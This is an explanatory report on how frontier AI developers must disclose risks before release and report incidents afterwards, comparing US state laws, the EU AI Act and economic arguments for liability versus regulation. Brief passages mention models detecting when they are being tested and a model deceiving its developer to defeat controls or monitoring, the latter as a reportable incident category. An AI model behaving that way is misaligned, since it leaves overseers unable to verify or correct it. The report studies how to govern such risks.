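# Advance Disclosure and After-the-Fact Monitoring of Frontier AI Developers

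## What is the difference between disclosure in advance and monitoring afterwards?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by how much computation they use for training, and often by their revenue as well. Until the public can use a new model, nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from its developer. A government that wants to limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, therefore has to obtain information from the developer. It can do so before or after the model goes into use.

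Advance disclosure (*ex ante*, in legal writing) requires a developer to give information before it deploys a model, including training plans, descriptions of safeguards and safety test results. After-the-fact monitoring (*ex post*) uses incident reports, usage data, investigations and lawsuits to find out what a deployed model or its developer has done.

People often confuse advance disclosure and after-the-fact monitoring with two stronger arrangements, approval and continuous supervision. Under approval, a developer may not deploy a model until a regulator agrees. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a form of licensing and compares it with the rule that companies may sell medicines only after proper testing. Under continuous supervision, officials can request documents, inspect premises and order changes throughout a model's life. American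 controls on dangerous pathogens come close to this. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, even if they sell nothing.

### Information, power and verification

Each of these arrangements combines what a regulator knows, what it may lawfully do, and how well it can verify, without relying on the developer's word, that a disclosure is true and complete. A regulator can have one of these without the others. For example, an agency might receive a thorough test report on a dangerous model but have no right to delay the release. A court might have ample power to award damages but learn of the danger only when the victims sue. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Its list of what a government body needs in order to use developers'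 reports separates the technical competence to understand them from the resources and legal authority to respond.

| Arrangement | Information | Power to act | Ability to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance disclosure | Plans, safeguards and test results before release | None over the release itself, unless another law grants it | Low, since the developer writes the documents |
| Approval | The same, plus whatever the regulator demands before deciding | Strong until release, because a refusal keeps the model off the market | Varies with the regulator's staff and access to the model |
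| After-the-fact monitoring | Real behaviour and real harm, once someone notices and reports it | Fines, damages, orders to restrict or withdraw | Better for harm in public view, poor for events inside the company |
| Continuous supervision | Both kinds, updated throughout | Orders at any stage, as far as the statute allows | Highest in principle, if the inspectors have the skills |

Approval is the strongest position in the table for controlling a release, but a regulator that cannot test the model itself will grant or refuse permission on the applicant's own evidence. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommended that governments begin with broad safety principles and have regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply, while urgently building up official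 expertise. Their case also assumes that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules, and close supervision is much less appealing if that is wrong.

### One model from plan to update

When a developer is planning to train a model larger than any it has built, a regulator could learn the intended design, computing power, data and training objectives, all of which Kolt and colleagues list as things developers could report. The regulator could not learn what the model will be able to do, because the developer does not know either. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as computing power grows, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly (researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are). But almost everything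 can still change at this stage, so a regulator with the authority could require a risk assessment or tighter security before training starts.

Once a developer has trained a model, its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it responds) are worth stealing. Anderljung and colleagues stress that thieves can take a model before its developer deploys it. A regulator could learn who holds the weights and how the company guards them. It could then order better protection or, with enough authority, a halt.

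Testing brings much firmer evidence of what the model can do. Company staff and outside experts measure its dangerous capabilities and try to make it misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. A report delivered at this stage can make the most difference, because the model can still be released without restrictions, released with added safeguards, or withheld. The report will still have gaps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task that someone might later give it.

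The developer may meanwhile have begun internal deployment, which means using the model for real work inside the company without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues observed that small trials and internal use blur the line between developing a model and deploying it. A company may also never intend to sell some of its models. If a regulator's rights begin at external deployment, when customers or the public gain access, the regulator may hear nothing about what happens before then.

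External deployment produces much more evidence, since users, researchers and criminals all try things that the testers did not. Much of that evidence stays with the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on what they made public. The average score for information about the effects of their models in use was 15%, the lowest of any area. A regulator's options after release depend on how the developer released the model. A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

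The model also keeps changing after launch. Customers retrain it on their own data, developers connect it to new tools, and users find better ways to prompt it. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. So a disclosure that was accurate on the day of release can go out of date. This is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information appears.

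As this sequence proceeds, a regulator can usually learn more but do less to change the outcome, and its ability to change the outcome falls most sharply when the weights leave the developer's control. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting choice between acting early, with measures that may turn out to be useless, and waiting for stronger evidence, by which time there may be no remedy left.

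### Information asymmetry

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows more than the other about something that matters to both. An AI developer knows more than the regulator about its model and the model's risks, and this difference can matter a great deal even with a simple test score.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks in breaking into computer systems, puts each task to it once in plain words, and records 10 successes. Another tester lets the same model reason step by step, gives it a search engine and a way to run code, allows 20 attempts at each task, and records 60. These figures are invented, but the techniques are real. Anderljung and colleagues describe how a few simple tools and worked examples make a model perform much better. A regulator who reads "10%" in a disclosure cannot tell whether the model is weak or the tester made too little effort, but the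 developer can, because it knows how many attempts it allowed, which tools it supplied and which runs it left out. To find out, the regulator would need the full record of the test, or access to the model so that its own staff could try harder.

Even an honest developer may not know how much harm its model could cause. Bommasani and colleagues note that evaluators have only a limited set of techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the harm a model could cause once in use. They also point out that developers can disclose only what they themselves know. A duty to disclose can therefore give a regulator information that the company already has, but however strict the duty, only further testing or experience with the model in use will reduce the ignorance they share.

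### From regulatory visibility to "trust but verify"

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper with 24 contributors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, sets out much of this agenda under the name "regulatory visibility". It suggests that governments could obtain this visibility through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. On enforcement, it contrasts penalties, which come after a breach, with licences, which come before the act. It describes licences as warranted only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the systems of that year. It also expresses doubt that licensing deployment alone would be enough, because a model can be stolen or used internally before it is deployed.

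The United States government adopted the reporting part within months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. By default, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the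 clusters.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary information but no authority to postpone a release, and the test results came from the companies themselves. Its reach was also narrow. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), thought that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, and Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that they covered only systems more advanced than any then in existence. The requirements rested on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, and Congress had passed no AI law to back them up. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome. In June 2026,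 however, he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access voluntarily.

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to combine information, power and verification in one statute. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut their models down and send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would not have required any agency to approve a model before its release.

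Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected more to which models it covered than to when its rules applied. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted a better empirical basis, and that month he asked three academic and policy leaders to supply one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

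A June 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues brought the phrase "trust but verify" into the debate. Trust means relying on developers' knowledge of their own technology, and verification means ensuring that someone independent can check their claims, with legal protection for outside researchers and for employees who report wrongdoing. Bommasani and colleagues based their case for verification partly on history. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while promoting doubt in public, and ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases show that a firm can withhold damaging knowledge for decades, which is reason enough to want a check, but they don't show how often AI developers do so.

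Bommasani and colleagues wanted monitoring afterwards as well. They proposed a system for reporting adverse events, modeled on those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. With such a system, regulators don't need to predict every kind of harm beforehand. They conceded that even mandatory reporting systems can suffer from low compliance. They took no position on any particular bill, which left open who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

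California enacted a version of the idea in 2025 as Senate Bill 53, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard the Californian law as a critical first step but think the state's capacity to evaluate models needs strengthening. It is still unclear whether a regulator gains more control by hearing about a model before its release or by watching what happens afterwards. It is also unclear how much of what it hears the regulator can check, when the developer knows so much more.

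## What must developers tell governments today, and when?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have binding rules on what frontier developers must disclose about severe risks. Congress has passed no equivalent, and Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to cooperate. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to frontier models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

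The three state laws closely resemble one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes them as sharing a core template. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common ground. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as signs of an emerging consensus. California's statute is therefore the best place to begin.

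### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the safety duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

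Those duties concern what the statute calls catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, the definition excludes a model that helps a human hacker at every step of a billion-dollar attack, because a person is directing it.

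A large developer must first publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it reviews all this before deciding to deploy. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff published by the testing organisation METR, that these commitments are legally binding. If a company has written that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without a certain safeguard, releasing the model without that safeguard breaks the law. California therefore has some control over releases, even though no official approves them.

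The framework binds the company only loosely, because the company can rewrite it. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could relax a threshold and release a model under the relaxed version before publishing the change. Its report on the model would still have to summarise the steps it took under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

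The second document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only their website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card, which many developers already publish with a model, satisfies the law if it contains this information.

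The statute doesn't list a minimum set of tests, and it requires summaries rather than full assessments. In the earlier example of a model that succeeded at 10 of 100 hacking tasks, the developer could report the score without saying how many attempts the model had or which tools it was given. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But an official would have to discover that the score was misleading before the state could act.

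The developer posts the framework and the transparency report on its website and doesn't have to send either to any agency. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers send two other kinds of information confidentially to the California Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents. California exempts both from its public records law, and the public will see only anonymised incident totals, in annual reports starting in 2027.

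Officials may also hear from employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if those staff report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Illinois has adopted similar protections, but New York's act itself contains none.

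Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may reach $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident violates the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably stronger than the law that will take effect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred releases that posed certain risks. It would also have required developers to adopt safety protocols before a release and provide them to the authorities, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

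Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating an amendment that would replace its substance. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts the definitions and most of the duties in California's law. It does not ban dangerous releases, and it caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original maximums.

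New York goes further than California in a few places. Frameworks must describe the developer's practices "in detail", and developers need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and charge large developers for the cost.

The act also requires large developers to register. Under the codified rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies only the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other details change, but don't have to mention any particular model's capabilities or release. The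 office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and may fine companies $1,000 a day for failing to file.

Registration at least gives officials contact details and a list of companies to watch. The office's power to make rules may matter more. The act allows it to consider further reporting duties if they would promote safety and transparency, and mentions information after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. New York could therefore ask for more advance information without passing another law, though the act does not require the office to do so.

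### Illinois' SB 315 and its audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act uses the same thresholds as the other two states and the same maximum penalties as New York. Confidential reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Starting in January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement much like New York's and renew it every year.

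The main new requirement is an annual audit by an outside organisation. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosures. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

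The auditor's report must cover any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls and the methods of the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer may keep those redactions even when officials ask for access. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so an audit might confirm that a developer followed its framework without establishing whether the framework was good.

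A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required similar audits every year from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law does not require audits. Illinois's audits are due to begin two years earlier than California's would have.

The Illinois act doesn't require large developers to have a framework until 2028. It sets no separate date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to begin with the rest of the law in 2027. For a year, Illinois will apparently require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. The gap may matter little in practice, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

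### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the EU has no revenue test. Its safety rules apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among those that have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, and companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to Commission guidelines cited by Kodama and Chen. Signatories must assess the risks of cyber offence and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control, so the EU's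 rules cover the risk of a hacker using a model as an assistant.

The act and the Code together require three main disclosures about a model. Article 52 of the act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its risks, the safeguards, and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also report serious incidents. Most of this is confidential, although the Code calls for signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this would help others assess or reduce severe risks.

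Article 101 of the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. An American state would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a comparable sum.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
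| Who is covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations or more, for models deployed in the EU |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general also receives incident reports | AI Office |
| What the public sees | Framework and transparency reports | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus redacted audits | Some summaries |
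| Registration or notification | None | Company details, every two years | Company details, every year | Each model that reaches the threshold |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

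### How much comes before a release?

Sorting the duties by date shows how little of this is advance disclosure about a particular model.

| Timing | Duty | Trigger and deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | EU notification | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | European Commission |
| Before release | Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | State office; company's name is public |
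| Before release | Safety framework | Standing document, with a yearly review in the three states | Public in the three states; AI Office in the EU |
| Before or after, by chance | Summaries of internal-use assessments (three states) | Every three months, or on another schedule | State office |
| By the moment of release | Transparency report (three states) | "Before, or concurrently with" deployment | Public |
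| By the moment of release | EU Model Report | When the model goes on the market; the full version may sometimes follow within 15 business days | AI Office |
| After the event | Change to a framework (three states) | 30 days after a material change | Public |
| After the event | Incident report | 24 hours to 15 days | Receiving authority |
| After the event | Audit (Illinois) | Every year from 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt | Public, with redactions |

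All three state laws require the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the model's deployment, so a developer can comply by publishing the report at the moment it releases the model. Wiley tells clients that New York requires the report before deployment, but the statute also allows publication at the same time.

The developer also has some say over when the duty arises. In all three states, selling a model to a handful of customers counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not. A developer can therefore run outside tests without a report. An update triggers the duty only if the new version is "substantially modified", and the developer's own framework explains how the company decides whether a change qualifies.

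The EU's Model Report has a similar limit. It gives the AI Office a fuller account than the public receives in California, but under the Code it is due only when the model reaches the market. A signatory acting in good faith may submit an interim report then and complete it up to 15 business days later. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Those evaluators may therefore know more than the AI Office in the weeks before a launch. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

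Article 52 gives earlier warning. A recital to the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, notes that developers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. A notification can arrive months before release. The notification shows that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do.

Suppose a large developer decides on 15 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, begins using it internally on 1 July and sells access from 15 September. It should notify the Commission about the model by 29 January, more than seven months before the launch. New York and Illinois would have the company's disclosure statement on file, but the statement would not cover this model. On 15 September, the company would publish its transparency report and send the AI Office its Model Report,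 or an interim version with the rest due by 6 October. If the company sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, the first to cover its internal use of this model could go out on 30 September, after the launch.

If the company instead assessed the risks of using the model internally before 1 July and sent its internal-use summary at the end of June, the three states would have about eleven weeks' notice of the risks it found. This is probably the most useful advance information the state laws can produce, but it is a by-product of a rule about internal use, and a company that releases a model soon after starting to use it internally may send the summary too late.

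No rule in the four jurisdictions specifically requires a developer to disclose its deployment plans. Officials have no general right to learn in advance when a company plans to launch a model, which customers will get it first, or whether the company will publish the weights. A transparency report must state the release date and intended uses, but by the day of release these are no longer plans. The framework describes how the company decides whether to deploy, and it can stay the same through many launches. New York comes closest, because its office can consider a rule on "sharing plans and protocols", a phrase that could cover release plans or only safety plans. Even Executive Order 14110, since revoked, did not require developers to disclose a launch date.

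### What counts as an incident, and how fast must a developer report it?

The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident, with four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

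Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt, the theft is not reportable under these definitions. If someone used the weights in a fatal attack six months later, the duty to report would arise then. A short deadline would therefore help officials respond to an attack that used stolen weights, but it could not warn them that such an attack had become possible. The EU's Code, by contrast, treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as reportable even if nobody has been harmed.

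| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights; no injury | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
| Loss of control causes a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test, raising catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline unless a listed harm occurs |
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; no injury, damage below $1 billion | No duty, unless the deception category applies | No duty, unless the deception category applies | 2 days |
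| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Only if it meets the state definition | Only if it meets the state definition | 15 days |

The deadlines also run from different moments. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its internal investigation to end. If engineers reached that point at noon on 1 March, the report would be due by noon on 4 March in New York and Illinois, and by 16 March in California if the same moment counted as discovery.

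All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within that time. That authority may not be the body that collects incident reports, and Wiley advises that in New York the developer must still report to the new office within 72 hours.

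A future federal rule could replace part of this system. Each state allows its agency to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California would not, so its emergency office might learn of incidents only through federal officials. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also includes comparable independent audits.

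The first report will often contain little detail. The states ask for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and their reporting forms must also include a question about whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. In the EU, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Those reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures that the signatory has taken or recommends. New York's office could ask for similar detail under its rule-making power, which expressly covers information after an incident.

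## When is it better to act before harm than after it?

Most of the duties in these laws apply when a developer releases a model or after something has gone wrong. Whether that is too late depends on the kind of harm and who would pay for it. Economists developed much of this reasoning in the 1980s for accidents and pollution.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares two ways of making a company careful. Under liability, a company may act as it thinks best but must pay for the harm it causes, usually because the victims sue. Under regulation, it must meet a safety standard before it may carry on the activity. Regulation in this sense goes further than advance disclosure.

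Shavell identified four factors that determine whether acting before harm works better than acting after it: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

### Who knows more about the risk?

A company that understands its own risks, and expects to pay for any harm, will choose precautions that fit those risks. A regulator that cannot tell a safe company from a dangerous one has to set the same standard for both, which will be too strict for the safe company and too lenient for the dangerous one. In Shavell's example, a man chops down a tree in his back yard, and no authority could know how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage. Rules set in advance are better suited to pasteurising milk, because officials can easily find out the right procedure.

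A frontier AI developer knows how many attempts its model needed to pass a hacking test and which safeguards failed along the way, and officials usually don't. If this difference in knowledge were the only consideration, a government should leave the precautions to the developer and make it pay if they fail.

In *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It prefers existing laws to new rules written for AI in advance, because courts have refined existing laws over decades and those laws provide remedies for actual harm. Its examples include discrimination in hiring and housing. Shavell's reasoning also supports liability in these cases, since the victim can often identify the company and the company can usually pay.

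Sometimes a regulator knows something about a risk that companies do not, a case Shavell also considered. For example, a government might have secret intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons, which would give it a reason to demand more care than a developer thinks necessary.

### Could the developer pay?

If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, it has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, noted that this happens often, "even if the party is a large firm". He put the problem in two expressions. Society wants the company to choose the level of spending on care, *x*, that minimises

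*x + p(x) × h*

where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and *h* is the harm it would do. A company that faces only liability minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *q* is the chance that the victims sue and *y* is everything the company owns. The two expressions match only when a suit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

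Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. (The figures here and in later examples about AI are illustrations, not estimates.) The precaution would reduce expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, a benefit to society of $500 million. But the developer has only $20 billion to lose, so its own expected loss would fall from $200 million to $100 million, saving it less than the precaution costs. A developer that considers only its finances would skip the precaution, leaving society $300 million worse off in expectation. The developer would need at least $40 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself.

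A regulator that ordered the precaution would recover that $300 million, provided it knew how well the precaution worked. If the precaution cut the risk by only a tenth, it would be worth $100 million to society, which is $100 million less than it cost. The developer is more likely than the regulator to know how much the precaution would cut the risk. That is a reason to rely on liability after harm, but the developer's limited assets are a reason to regulate beforehand, and both reasons can apply to the same decision.

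A harm can easily exceed a developer's means. Under the thresholds in the state laws, the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic would equal about two years' revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that policymakers have often preferred to impose costs after the event, but makes an exception for harm too large for anyone to compensate for. The exception covers catastrophic risks and risks to national security.

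Insurance can narrow the gap only a little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as the way the liability system works in practice, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to insist on precautions. But insurers can regulate only what liability covers. A developer with $20 billion has little reason to insure the other $80 billion of a $100 billion loss unless a law requires it.

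Even a developer that could pay the full $100 billion might skip the precaution if it underestimated the risk. If it put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would value the precaution at $50 million and skip it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, charging a developer afterwards for all the damage it does leads to the right decisions if the developer and society agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it releases products that society would rather hold back.

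A regulator could correct for this by charging the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the damage. But the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and the developer could lower the charge by pretending to be more pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that developers are more optimistic than society. If this assumption holds, a developer's better knowledge of its model is a weaker argument for liability than it first appears, because a developer can know its model well and still underestimate its dangers.

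### Would it face a lawsuit, and what would each system cost?

Liability also fails when victims don't sue. Shavell gave three common reasons: nobody can trace the harm to its source, it appears only after many years, or each victim loses too little to bother. The first is probably the most serious for AI. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model, let alone which one. If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the conversation. Even if investigators identify the model, a court may hold the attacker responsible and not the developer.

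In the example above, a developer that could pay the full $100 billion would still skip the precaution if it thought the chance of a successful suit was below 40%, because its expected saving would then be less than $200 million.

Liability is cheaper to run than regulation because courts act only after somebody suffers harm, whereas a regulator must also check companies that will never cause any. Shavell returned to this point almost thirty years later in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). Lawsuits are expensive, though, and Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts among the costs.

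This advantage is small for frontier AI, because few companies train such models and checking each new one would cost little compared with a harm of several billion dollars. The burden on the companies may matter more. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb the cost of seeking approval much more easily than a startup can, so requiring approval could protect them from competition. The revenue threshold in the American state laws avoids much of this problem, but it also means officials learn less about smaller developers.

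Together, the four factors favor relying mainly on liability for ordinary harms. If a model gives one customer bad advice and the customer loses $50,000, the developer can pay and the customer knows whom to sue. The case for early regulation is much stronger for the harms that the state laws call catastrophic, because even a perfectly informed developer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay.

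### Why use both?

Governments seldom have to choose between acting before harm and acting after it. A drug company must test a medicine before selling it and may still have to compensate patients it injures. Shavell found that combining the two methods usually works better than using either alone. He illustrated this with a group of companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator cannot tell the companies apart and relies on a standard alone, its best option is to require each one to spend $86.12 on care.

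| Each company's assets | Chance of a suit | Better method if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

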